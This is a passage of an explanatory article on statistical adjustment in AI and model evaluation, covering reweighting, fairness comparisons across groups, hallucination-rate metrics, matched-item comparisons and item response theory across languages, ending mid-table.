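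The study is far from this extreme because each model contributes only a tenth of the difficulty measure, and difficulty comes from the original prompts while the final scores come from the rewrites. But three of the ten models belong to the Gemma 3 family, so prompts that are hard for that family are more likely to end up in the hard strata. A prompt that the models happened to fail in one run also lands in a harder stratum than it should, and its rewrites will tend to score better than the original did even if the new style made no difference.

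An evaluator can reduce the risk by measuring difficulty with models outside the comparison, or by using labels that existed before any of the models answered, such as the five difficulty levels in the mathematics benchmark MATH-500.

### Usage weights with few graded answers

Reweighting to a usage-based mix especially hurts precision when experts have to grade the answers, because few items are graded and weighting reduces the effective sample size further. Cheap signals, such as an automated judge's scores, are available for every item but may be biased.

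Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, combine the two. Their deployment-weighted score is

graded average − β × (judge's average on graded items − judge's average on all items)

Every average weights each item by q/p, where q is the share of that item's type in deployment and p is its share in the benchmark. The number β reflects how closely the judge's scores track the experts' grades.

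For example, suppose experts grade a random 100 of 500 items and the model's weighted accuracy on those is 74%. The judge's weighted average is 80% on the graded items but 77% on all 500, which suggests the graded items were slightly easier than the rest. If β is 0.8, the estimate becomes 74 − 0.8 × 3 = 71.6%. The judge doesn't need to be accurate for this to work. If it gave every answer 10 points too many, both of its averages would rise by 10 and the estimate would stay the same.

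The method cannot correct a mistaken target mix. The proof treats the weights as known, but a company would normally estimate them from a sample of its queries. The proof also assumes that a model does equally well on benchmark items and on users' queries of the same type.

Zhang and colleagues tested their approach with three models on eight benchmarks, using between 50 and 200 graded items at a time. Using graded items alone gave a mean squared error about 5.5 times that of the combined method. But the tests only measured a model's accuracy at different levels of a feature, such as difficulty or question length. Zhang and colleagues offer only theory for deployment-weighted scores.

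### Predicting a score on a new benchmark

Importance sampling applies the same weights without sorting items into strata. Each item's weight is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution it came from. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used this in *Importance Sampling is All You Need* to predict a model's performance on a new coding benchmark before anyone had written the tests to check its answers.

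They converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its content. They then trained one neural network to estimate how probable a prompt is in the old benchmark and another to estimate how probable it is in the new one. The ratio of the two estimates is the prompt's weight, and the weighted average of the old scores is the prediction. To stop a few prompts from dominating, they lowered the largest tenth of the weights to a common limit, which makes the prediction more stable but can bias it.

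The experiments used four CodeLlama models and two collections of programming problems, one with 1,140 prompts and the other with 992. Each collection was used to predict scores on the other. The predictions were off by an average of 1.1 points on CodeBLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely generated code resembles a reference solution. The error was about 2 points for the share of problems solved, which was tested with only one model.

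These errors may be small because the two collections had similar scores anyway. A simple linear regression, which Shi and colleagues included for comparison, had an average error of 1.7 points. For each model, its errors in the two directions were equal in size and opposite in sign, as they would be if it predicted that the score on the new collection equals the score on the old one. If so, reweighting reduced the average error by only about 0.6 points compared with making no adjustment.

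Even that improvement depends on the number of samples and prompts. When the networks drew 100 random samples per prompt instead of 10, the average error rose to about 1.9 points. With only 100 prompts in each collection, errors reached 17 points.

The method also depends on overlap, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge is hard to achieve across programming languages or subject areas. Their two collections covered largely similar coding tasks, so the results do not show how well the method would work on a very different benchmark.

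### What a failed reweighting shows

A failure of reweighting to improve a prediction does not prove that models behave differently on similar items in the new domain. Afrin and Shihab (2026) show why in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. They studied language models that act as judges and state the probability that an answer is correct. Of the answers that a well-calibrated judge rates at 80%, about 80% are correct. Developers can recalibrate a judge by fitting a formula that converts its stated probabilities into more accurate ones, but a formula fitted on mathematics questions may not work for summaries.

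In theory, reweighting can solve this problem. If w is the exact ratio of an item's probability in the new domain to its probability in the old one, then

average error in the new domain = average of (w × error) in the old domain

If the old and new domains overlap, and similar items have the same chance of being correct in both, a formula that minimizes the weighted error in the old domain also minimizes the error in the new one.

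Reweighting can fail in practice for four reasons: the link between items and correctness may have changed, the domains may not overlap, the estimated weights may be wrong, or there may be too little data. Afrin and Shihab compared results on constructed data, where they knew the truth, with real transfers between eight domains. The table shows the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

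| Data | No weights | Estimated weights | Exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed so that weighting should help | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Constructed with a changed link to correctness | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real transfers between domains | 0.362 | 0.362 | unknown |

The first row shows that their software works when the assumptions hold. Weighting made no difference on the real transfers, as in the second row, but here the cause they found was a lack of overlap. A classifier using only the words in the questions could separate the two domains almost perfectly. The failed reweighting doesn't rule out that another way of representing the questions would reveal more overlap, or that the link to correctness also changed.

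The effective sample size did not reveal the lack of overlap between the old and new items. Its median was 23.9 out of a possible 24, which would normally suggest that weighting had barely reduced precision. But the weights were nearly equal because all the old items looked about equally unlike the new ones. A high effective sample size shows that no small group of items dominates the score, which can be true even when there is no overlap.

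When the domains don't overlap, a few graded answers from the new one can help more than weights. Afrin and Shihab tested this by fitting recalibration formulas on 16 answers from each new domain instead of on the old domain. For Platt scaling, which has two adjustable numbers, this cut the share of transfers that made the judge worse from 34% to 12%. For temperature scaling, which has one, the share fell from 13% to 9%. Temperature scaling had less to gain because it already transferred fairly well without any answers from the new domain. Each test used only 24 items, so the averages over hundreds of transfers are more reliable than the result for any one pair of domains.

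## Which differences should an evaluator adjust for?

A model can predict as well as possible for two groups and still make more errors for one of them. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will need surgery within a year, and its records only let it sort them into low-risk and high-risk groups. Of the low-risk patients, 10% will need surgery, so the best prediction for each is "no", which is wrong 10% of the time. Of the high-risk patients, 60% will need it, so the best prediction is "yes", which is wrong 40% of the time.

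| | Low-risk patients | High-risk patients | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Group B | 20% | 80% | 34% |

The error rate is 18 points higher in group B, but no model could lower it using these records. If we standardize both groups to an equal mix of low-risk and high-risk patients, the error rate is 25% in each.

Other common comparisons give conflicting results for the same model, even though it applies the same rule to everyone. Among patients who will need surgery, it misses 40% in group A and 4% in group B, so it looks unfair to A. Among patients who won't, it wrongly predicts surgery for 10% in group A and 64% in group B, so it looks unfair to B.

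In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examine several ways groups can differ. The best possible prediction does not guarantee equal average performance across groups in any of these cases. A performance gap alone is therefore weak evidence that the developers built a model badly, and the right adjustment depends on how the groups differ.

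### How groups can differ

Pfohl and colleagues draw causal diagrams with three variables: the group, the model's input features, and the outcome it predicts. They don't treat the group as a cause, so they link it to another variable with a double-headed arrow, which means that some unrecorded factor, such as access to medical care, affects that variable and differs between groups.

```
Covariate shift:      group ↔ features → outcome
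Outcome shift:        features → outcome ↔ group
Label shift:          group ↔ outcome → features
Presentation shift:   outcome → features ↔ group
```

Sometimes the features cause the outcome, as smoking causes heart disease. Under covariate shift, one group smokes more, but people with the same features have the same risk in either group. The hospital example is a covariate shift. Under outcome shift, both groups smoke equally, but smokers in one group have a higher risk, perhaps because they get worse treatment.

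In other cases the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Under label shift, the disease is more common in one group but produces the same symptoms in both. Under presentation shift, it is equally common but produces different symptoms. Groups can also differ in both the features and the outcome, which Pfohl and colleagues call complex shift.

In the paper, a variable explains a gap if giving every group the same mix of that variable would remove the gap, whichever performance measure the evaluator uses. The candidates are the features, the true outcome, and the model's score, which is the probability it assigns to the outcome. The table shows which of them is guaranteed to explain the gap left by the best possible model.

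| Kind of shift | Model that ignores the group | Model that uses the group |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Features or score | Features or score |
| Label | True outcome | Score |
| Outcome, presentation or complex | None of the three | Score |

In the last column, comparing people with equal scores always removes the gap because the best model that uses the group is calibrated within each group, so people with the same score have the same risk regardless of group. Under outcome shift, a model that ignores the group gives the same score to people with different risks, so the same comparison doesn't remove the gap.

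### Measuring what the adjustment leaves

To test whether a variable explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues compute a statistic for each group a:

T_a = group a's score − the population's score, reweighted to resemble group a

Each case's weight is proportional to the probability that a case with the same value of the control variable belongs to group a. If the hospital's two groups are the same size, 20% of low-risk patients and 80% of high-risk patients belong to group B. With these weights, the whole population has the same mix of risk levels as group B and an error rate of 34%. Group B's own error rate is also 34%, so T_B is zero and the risk level explains the gap.

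These weights can't become extreme because they are based on a probability, which can't exceed 1. Reweighting group a to resemble the population would require dividing by that probability, which gives huge weights to cases that are rare in group a.

But the population includes group a, so T_a partly compares the group with itself. If group a makes up 90% of cases at every value of the control variable, T_a is a tenth of the difference between group a and the other cases. The same T_a can therefore correspond to a much larger value of that difference for a majority than for a small minority.

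T_a is also uninformative when the features almost perfectly predict a person's group. The reweighted population then consists almost entirely of group a, so T_a is close to zero however large the gap is. Pfohl and colleagues note that controlling for the features is then enough to explain any gap, but this happens because the groups' features barely overlap, and it isn't evidence that the model treats similar people alike.

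### Simulations and census data

Pfohl and colleagues simulated each kind of shift with two groups and a single feature, using 50,000 cases for training and 20,000 for testing. The results generally matched the theory. For models that ignored the group, controlling for the feature removed the gap only under covariate shift or when the feature nearly identified the group. Controlling for the true outcome generally worked only under label shift. Because the data were generated to follow the diagrams and training data was plentiful, the simulations test the mathematics, not whether real groups differ in these ways.

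The researchers also used Californian census records for two prediction tasks, dividing people into six groups by race and ethnicity. One task was to predict which working adults earned more than $50,000 a year. The share who did ranged from 20% among Hispanic people to 50% among white people. The other task was to predict which people aged 65 or under with earnings below $30,000 had public health insurance. Coverage ranged from 29% among Asian people to 51% among Black people.

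On the income task, features such as education, occupation and working hours explained more of the gaps between groups and the population, and adding a person's group to the model's inputs improved its predictions only slightly. On the insurance task, the features generally did not explain the gaps, and adding group membership improved predictions for nearly every group. So people with the same recorded features had different chances of being insured depending on their group, but the data don't show why.

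The income result may partly reflect a lack of overlap. The features include place of birth, which often reveals a person's ethnicity and so pushes T_a towards zero.

One result on the income task points to poor fit. The smallest group, which combined American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, made up less than 1% of the data. The scores of the model that ignored group membership matched actual incomes for the other groups but not for this one. Adding group membership to the features didn't fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have had too few examples from this group.

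### A bad model can pass the test

Suppose the hospital's developers had few records of high-risk patients, and their model predicts "no surgery" for everyone. The model is still wrong for 10% of low-risk patients, but now it is also wrong for 60% of high-risk patients.

| | Best possible model | Badly fitted model | T_a for the badly fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 16% | 20% | 0 |
| Group B | 34% | 50% | 0 |

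The bad model lowers accuracy by 16 points for group B and only 4 for group A. T_a is zero for both groups because the model still handles patients with the same risk level alike. Pfohl and colleagues warn that under covariate shift, any model that ignores group membership passes the test that controls for features, however poor it is. The adjustment can therefore hide poor performance for a group.

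Controlling for the score has a similar weakness. A model can be calibrated in every group without using information that would separate a group's high-risk members from its low-risk ones.

Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend reporting adjusted results alongside each group's ordinary score. An evaluator can also check whether more data or a separate model would lower a group's error rate. If a better model reduced group B's error rate from 50% to 34%, those 16 percentage points of error were avoidable.

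This check is especially important for language models. Pfohl and colleagues' theory concerns yes-or-no outcomes that the available information cannot fully predict, and they tested it on tabular data. A hard exam question, however, usually has a right answer that a better model could find. If one language has more hard questions than another, adjusting for difficulty may account for the gap in scores, but that doesn't mean the errors are unavoidable.

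### When the data leave people out

So far we have assumed that the data represent the people on whom the hospital will use the model. If they don't, the consequences depend on what determined who got into the data. Selection by features or group is relatively harmless, because the best model that uses both stays calibrated in each group, although average error rates can change with the mix of people. Selection that depends on both the outcome and the group is much worse:

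```
outcome → inclusion in the data ← group
```

Inclusion is a collider here, so analyzing only the included cases can create a false link between group and outcome. In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues kept 80% of each group's cases without the outcome. Of the cases with the outcome, they kept 50% in one group and 25% in the other.

Suppose 200 people from each group all have a true risk of 50%. In the first group, 50 people with the outcome and 80 without it remain in the data, so the risk appears to be 50/130 = 38%. In the second, 25 and 80 remain, so it appears to be 25/105 = 24%. The best model for these data would give the two groups different scores even though their true risks are the same.

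T_a wouldn't reveal the error if the evaluator controlled for the score, because the model is perfectly calibrated on the cases that remain. The error comes from the missing cases, and the evaluator can't correct it by reweighting the remaining ones without knowing how the selection worked. An AI company could face the same problem if it learns of wrong answers from complaints and one group of users complains less often. It could instead follow up on a random sample of answers from each group.

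### Is the disparity something to control away?

Even when an adjustment is statistically correct, using it involves a value judgement. In the census data, white workers were two and a half times as likely as Hispanic workers to earn more than $50,000. Controlling for education and occupation shows whether the model does equally well for people with similar education and jobs. But it also takes unequal access to schools and jobs as given, and that inequality may be what the evaluator is worried about.

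In the hospital example, adjusting for risk would likewise remove from the comparison the effects of any worse care that group B received in the past. But the model still makes a wrong prediction for 34% of group B's patients, and that unadjusted figure is the relevant one for a hospital deciding whether the model is accurate enough to use on them.

Pfohl and colleagues assume that predicting outcomes accurately for each group serves fairness, but they caution against taking this for granted. They leave open when it is justified to control for unequal outcomes. The diagram can show what an adjustment removes, but someone still has to decide whether to ignore it in the evaluation.

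### Adjusting away a real difference

In a comparison between models, holding a mediator fixed removes part of the effect, as it did with answer length. Suppose two coding agents work on the same tasks. Both succeed 80% of the time when they test their code before submitting and 40% of the time when they don't. The careful agent tests its code on 90% of tasks and the careless one on 50%, so they succeed on 76% and 60% of tasks overall.

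```
agent → testing → success
```

Testing is a mediator here, so an analyst who compares only runs with testing, or only runs without it, misses the careful agent's 16-point lead.

Holding testing fixed can also create a false difference. Suppose both agents skip testing more often on hard tasks, but the careful agent skips it almost only on those, while the careless agent also skips it on many easy ones. Among runs without testing, the careful agent's tasks are harder on average, so it can look worse even if the two agents would do equally well on the same tasks without testing. Testing is a collider here as well as a mediator, because both the agent and the task's difficulty affect it. An evaluator who wants to know how the agents differ apart from testing must also adjust for difficulty.

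### Hallucination rates and a model's own failures

Evaluators can make a similar mistake by counting only the questions a model failed. Suppose models P and Q get the same 100 questions and may decline to answer. Each model's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it didn't answer correctly.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
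| Model P | 90 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Model Q | 50 | 15 | 35 | 30% |

P's rate is twice as high, but Q gives more than twice as many wrong answers. Of the 96 answers P gives, 6 are wrong (6%), compared with 15 of the 65 Q gives (23%).

The rates differ so much from the counts because they cover different questions, 10 for P and 50 for Q. Whether a question counts depends on both its difficulty and the model:

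```
model → failure ← difficulty
```

Suppose Q also failed the ten questions that P failed and guessed on the same six of them. Q's lower rate then comes entirely from 40 other questions, which P answered correctly.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a rate of this kind for its factual knowledge benchmark, AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it as the proportion of incorrect guesses when a model doesn't know the answer. In practice, "doesn't know" means that the model didn't give a fully correct answer, as the formula in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows:

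hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rates for leading models varied widely in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The benchmark's page lists 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These figures alone don't show how many wrong answers each model gave, because that also depends on accuracy. A model with 68% accuracy and a 59% rate would be wrong on 19% of all questions, while one with 30% accuracy and a 30% rate would be wrong on 21%.

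For some models, we can calculate the number of wrong answers from the benchmark's net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis reports 68% accuracy and a net score of 46 for Claude Fable 5.1, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrong and had a hallucination rate of about 22/32 = 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1, which had the higher hallucination rate, gave more wrong answers but also more correct ones.

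The hallucination rate was more misleading for an older pair of models on an earlier version of the benchmark. The Decoder reported rates of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 64% for Grok 4, and noted that a high rate indicates overconfidence rather than ignorance. The models' net scores were 13 and 1, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Together, these figures imply that Gemini answered about 41% of questions wrong and Grok about 39%. The 24-point gap in hallucination rate thus corresponds to a gap of only about 2 points in wrong answers.

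The same article defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. That definition must be wrong, because the article also gives Gemini an accuracy of 54%, and a model can't answer 54% of questions correctly and 88% incorrectly.

A model's hallucination rate can also rise when the model improves. If P learned the answers to the four questions it declined, its six remaining failures would all be wrong answers, and its rate would rise from 60% to 100%. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the Intelligence Index, the company's overall ranking, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. P would gain 0.4 points for accuracy and lose 2 for its hallucination rate, a net loss of 1.6 points.

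Penalizing guesses makes sense because, as Artificial Analysis (2025) argued when it launched the benchmark, tests without a penalty for wrong answers encourage models to attempt every question. The net score includes this penalty and counts all questions, so P scores 84, Q scores 35, and learning the four answers would raise P's score to 88.

The hallucination rate is easier to interpret when the models being compared have about the same accuracy. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The newer model must therefore have given far fewer wrong answers. But the benchmark changed between the scores for GPT-6 Astra (51%) and GPT-6.2 Astra (59%), so the rise isn't evidence that OpenAI's models got worse. Version 1.1 halved the number of questions to 3,000, dropped ones that had become too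 easy, and added new ones. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

To measure how readily models guess, an evaluator could choose the questions before seeing any model's results. For example, the evaluator could ask every model the same questions about invented people or events, for which declining is always the right response.

### Choosing the variables

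An evaluator can choose what to adjust for in six steps:

1. State the question, including the outcome and the target mix. For example, how many more of next month's tasks would succeed if agent C handled all of them instead of agent D?
2. Draw the diagram from what is known about how the data arose. Include important factors that nobody recorded and whatever determined which cases are in the data.
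3. Adjust for common causes of the model choice and the outcome, such as task difficulty in a router's log. If several factors link the two, the adjustment has to deal with every one of those links.
4. Leave out anything the model affects, such as testing, answer length or failure. If the question is about the model's effect apart from one of these, hold that one fixed and also adjust for whatever affects both it and the outcome.
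5. For a gap between groups, decide which differences count as background and give the reason. Report the unadjusted gap too, and check whether a better model could reduce the errors.
6. If an important variable is missing, collect it or narrow the claim. If experts disagree about an arrow, report the result under each version of the diagram.

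## When can subgroups be compared on matched items?

Once an evaluator has decided which differences to adjust for, the most direct method is matching. The evaluator pairs cases in one group with similar cases in the other, drops any without a match, and compares scores on the rest. Questions can be matched too, for example an English question with its Swahili translation.

### Who is left after matching

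Exact matching requires partners to be identical on the chosen features. In the earlier hospital example, with 100 patients per group, group A has 80 low-risk and 20 high-risk patients, and group B has 20 low-risk and 80 high-risk patients. Only 20 low-risk pairs and 20 high-risk pairs are possible, so 60 patients in each group are left unmatched. The error rate among the 40 pairs is 25% in both groups, but this is the rate for an equal mix of low-risk and high-risk patients, which neither full group has.

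To describe group B instead, the evaluator can find a partner for every B patient by using each of A's 20 high-risk patients four times. The error rate is then 34% in both groups. This keeps all of group B, but the estimate is noisier because 80 of the 100 partners are the same 20 people reused.

Exact matching becomes impractical when there are many features. Five features with four levels each make 1,024 combinations, and most cases will have no twin. Propensity-score matching replaces the features x with a single number,

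e(x) = P(group B | x)

which is the estimated chance that a case with those features belongs to group B. The evaluator pairs cases with nearly equal scores, often setting a maximum difference called a caliper. Two partners can still look quite different. A man of 30 and a woman of 60 may both have a score of 0.4. But if the scores are right, cases with the same score have the same mix of ages and sexes in both groups, so the differences even out over many pairs. Since the scores are only estimates, the evaluator should check that they did even out.

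An evaluator can also resample the test set, drawing cases from each group until both have the same composition. The resulting comparison applies to the composition the evaluator chose. Drawing fewer cases of a common kind discards data, and drawing rare cases more than once adds no information.

None of these methods balances a feature that nobody recorded, and none corrects a wrong label.

### Speech recognition for Black and white speakers

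*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. It measured the word error rate, the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said.

Age and gender also affect how well these systems work, so the researchers used propensity scores to match clips on speaker age, speaker gender and clip length. They started with 4,445 clips of Black speakers and 4,372 of white speakers. With a strict caliper of 0.001, they matched 2,141 clips from each group, which excluded more than half of the clips and nine of the 51 white speakers.

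| | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Matched clips, average of five systems | 35% | 19% |
| Matched clips, Microsoft (best) | 27% | 15% |
| Matched clips, Apple (worst) | 45% | 23% |
| Identical phrases, Microsoft | 13% | 7% |
| Identical phrases, Apple | 28% | 12% |

The last two rows come from a second, more closely matched comparison. Koenecke and colleagues found 206 pairs of short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the". In each pair, a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age said the same words, so the remaining gap had to come from how the words sounded, including pronunciation, rhythm and possibly the recording itself.

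The paper calls the gap on identical phrases "equally large", which is true of the ratio, since error rates for Black speakers were about twice as high in both comparisons. In percentage points, the average gap shrank from 16 to about 10 on identical phrases. Matching also leaves out sentences that only one group tends to say. For example, one Black speaker said "he a pastor", without "is", as is common in African American Vernacular English. A white speaker is unlikely to have said the same thing, so this comparison can't show how well the systems handle such sentences.

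A bigger problem is that all the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and all the white speakers in California. With no overlap in region, matching these recordings could not separate race from region. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge this but think dialect is the main cause. A linguist counted dialect features in 150 clips of Black speakers, and clips with more of them had higher error rates. The median error rate was 20% in Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used the fewest dialect features, and 38% in Princeville, North Carolina, where they used the most. The Rochester rate was close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. But the Princeville interviews were older than the rest and recorded on cassette, so sound quality may explain part of the difference between Rochester and Princeville.

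The gap has also appeared in newer recordings. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) studied conversations between nurses and patients at home. Amazon's general transcription service had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. These figures don't show that speech recognition got worse after 2020, because the recordings are of a different kind.

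### Chest X-rays with doubtful labels

Matching is less useful when the labels themselves may be biased. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three public collections totaling about 708,000 chest X-rays. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of images labeled as showing disease that the model marks as healthy ("no finding"). In the largest collection, MIMIC-CXR, this rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. In the smallest collection, it was highest for men and for patients over 80, though the over-80 estimate came from few images.

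Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that these gaps could have several causes. The groups may differ in characteristics such as age, in how common each disease is, or in how accurately doctors diagnosed them.

Disease rates matter because the study used the same cutoff for everyone. In CheXpert, another of the three collections, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had the label "no finding", depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. Suppose an unclear image is four times as common among healthy patients as among sick ones. A patient with this image has a 26% chance of being healthy if 8% of their group is healthy, and a 50% chance if 20% is. If a model can recognize the group from the image and marks patients as healthy when their chance is above 40%, it will mark patients with this image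 as healthy only in the healthier group. It will therefore miss more disease in that group, even if every label is correct.

If Black patients in a dataset are younger on average, an effect of age could look like a racial gap. Resampling the test set so that the groups have the same age distribution would remove that effect. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) corrected the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR test sets for differences in population and disease rates, which reduced the disparities by race and sex but did not eliminate them.

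Resampling can't fix wrong diagnoses. Suppose 100 patients in one group are sick, but doctors missed the disease in 20 of them, so those 20 are labeled "no finding". A model that repeats the doctors' mistakes agrees with every label and looks perfect, while a model that detects the disease in all 100 is marked wrong on 20 and seems to overdiagnose. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each image collection at random into training and test sets, so any bias in the doctors' diagnoses would appear in both.

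They had themselves warned that the labels might contain doctors' biases, which a model could amplify. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that these data can't show whether the models are fair, and that the best remedy for biased labels is to have the images relabeled. The existing labels are also noisy, because software extracted them from radiologists' written reports.

Newer models still have large gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports underdiagnosis rates on MIMIC-CXR that differ by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. The objection about disease rates applies here too, since the two age groups probably differ in health.

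### Faces made to match

Researchers can create similar cases instead of searching for them. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) used an image generator to produce series of faces that differed in one attribute, such as skin tone or hair length, and were otherwise as alike as possible. People then judged what each face looked like, and the researchers compared these judgements with the output of gender classifiers.

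An earlier method based on ordinary photographs had pointed to bias by gender and skin color, while the synthetic faces pointed to bias by gender, hair length, age and facial hair. Both results could be accurate if hair length and skin color were correlated in the photographs. The programs would then make more errors on photographs of darker-skinned women even if skin color itself had no effect. But an image generator is also trained on photographs, so changing the skin tone may slightly change other features too, which is why the human judgements were needed.

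### Are translated questions equally hard?

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested whether a question and its translation, which look like an ideal matched pair, are equally hard. They ran about 100 language models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, on two translated benchmarks. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and their version of Global MMLU has 400 questions on many subjects in seven languages.

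They used item response theory, which educational testers developed to separate a test taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form, the probability that a model with ability θ correctly answers an item with difficulty b is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If ability equals difficulty, the probability of a right answer is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73%, and if it is one unit lower, 27%. These units are called logits. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the table of right and wrong answers.

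More complex versions give each item a discrimination (how sharply the chance of success rises with ability) and a guessing rate (the chance of success for a very weak model). *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that many items with low discrimination had wrong answer keys. This makes sense, because a better model is no more likely than a weaker one to give an answer that the key wrongly counts as correct.

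An item has differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for one group than for another of equal overall ability. Here, the "groups" are the same models working in two languages. The formula depends only on θ − b, so it can't tell whether the models are less able in Swahili or all the Swahili items are harder. To get around this, testers choose anchors, which are items they assume to be equally hard in both languages. In a simple version of the test, the shift for item j is

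shift_j = (b_j in Swahili − b_j in English) − average of this difference over the anchors

Suppose the anchors are 2 logits harder in Swahili on average. An item that is also 2 logits harder has no DIF. An item that is 3.5 logits harder has a shift of 1.5 logits, which would lower a model's chance of success from 50% to 18%.

Dhar and colleagues compared each language with English and counted an item as having DIF if its shift was statistically significant.

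| | Tested items with DIF | Range across languages | Average size of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48.3% | 34–63% | 1.14 logits |
| Global MMLU | 31.8% | 21–69% | 1.50 logits |

Swahili had the highest share on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. The average shifts partly reflect noise, because they ignore direction and so random increases and decreases don't cancel out. Noise affects the percentages less, because they count only shifts too large to attribute to chance.

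This matters most for comparisons between languages. When two models answer the same Swahili questions, a bad translation usually makes the question harder for both. MGSM's model rankings were fairly stable. Dhar and colleagues used the results in one language to choose half of the items, and scores on those items in another language ranked models in nearly the same order as the full test, with a typical correlation of 0.95.

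### Choosing the anchors

The DIF test depends on the anchors, and choosing them can be circular. Dhar and colleagues used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages, based on the same answers they used for the test. They therefore tested for DIF only the three quarters of items that had already varied most. If none of the anchors had DIF, the share of items with DIF would be about 36% for the whole of MGSM and 24% for the whole of Global MMLU.

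A more serious problem arises if most translations are flawed in the same way. Suppose clumsy wording makes 70 of 100 items one logit harder and leaves 30 unchanged. The 70 items keep the same order among themselves, so their rankings vary less and most of the anchors will probably come from them. The test would then use the flawed translations as the baseline and flag the 30 good ones as unusually easy.

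Choosing anchors with half of the models and testing for DIF with the other half would keep the same chance patterns from influencing both steps. But it wouldn't help with a flaw that affects most items, because the flaw would appear in both halves' results. A better safeguard is for bilingual experts to choose the anchors before seeing any scores.

### Mistranslation or real weakness?

Even a correct DIF result doesn't show why an item is harder, because a mistranslation and a model's weakness in the language could produce the same DIF. Swahili speakers traditionally count the hours from sunrise, so "saa tatu", literally "hour three", means nine o'clock. If a translator turns "three o'clock" into "saa tatu", the Swahili problem has a different answer from the English one, and a model that understands Swahili well will be marked wrong. If the translator correctly writes "saa tisa" and the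 model takes it to mean nine o'clock, the model has a weakness in Swahili.

To find out which it is, the evaluator can have bilingual reviewers check the flagged items and correct any translation errors, then run the models again. If a corrected item is no longer unusually hard, the translation was the problem. If the translation was already right, the item belongs in the test, because Swahili speakers will ask about the time too. Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing unstable items, but removing an item without checking it could hide the weakness the evaluator wants to find.

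Matched pairs can also be lost when a model doesn't answer. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models the same psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English. The models gave no valid answer to 9.48% of items in Chinese and 17.16% in English. For Kimi-K2, the figures were about 6% and 34%. Averaging all valid answers in each language would compare different sets of questions. Keeping only questions answered in both languages restores the pairs, but excludes those the model didn't validly answer in one or both languages.

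### Near-tied models from different families

DIF can also occur between families of models, such as Llama and Qwen. An item shows DIF if one family does better on it than the models' abilities would predict. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (September 2026) asked whether such items determine the order of nearly tied models on leaderboards.

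Zheng and Yang used existing results for thousands of models from five families on five benchmarks. To avoid circularity, they divided the people and organizations that had uploaded the models into two halves. They used one half's models to find the items with the least differential item functioning (DIF), scored the other half's models on those items, and then swapped the halves. The shortened test kept half of the items, weighted so that each subject and difficulty level counted as much as in the full test.

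They then counted how often the shortened test reversed the order of two models from different families whose full scores were within one percentage point. Some reversals would happen with any shorter test, so they also drew 1,000 random tests of the same length with the same mix of subjects and difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reversals on low-DIF items | Reversals on random items (median) |
|---|---|---|
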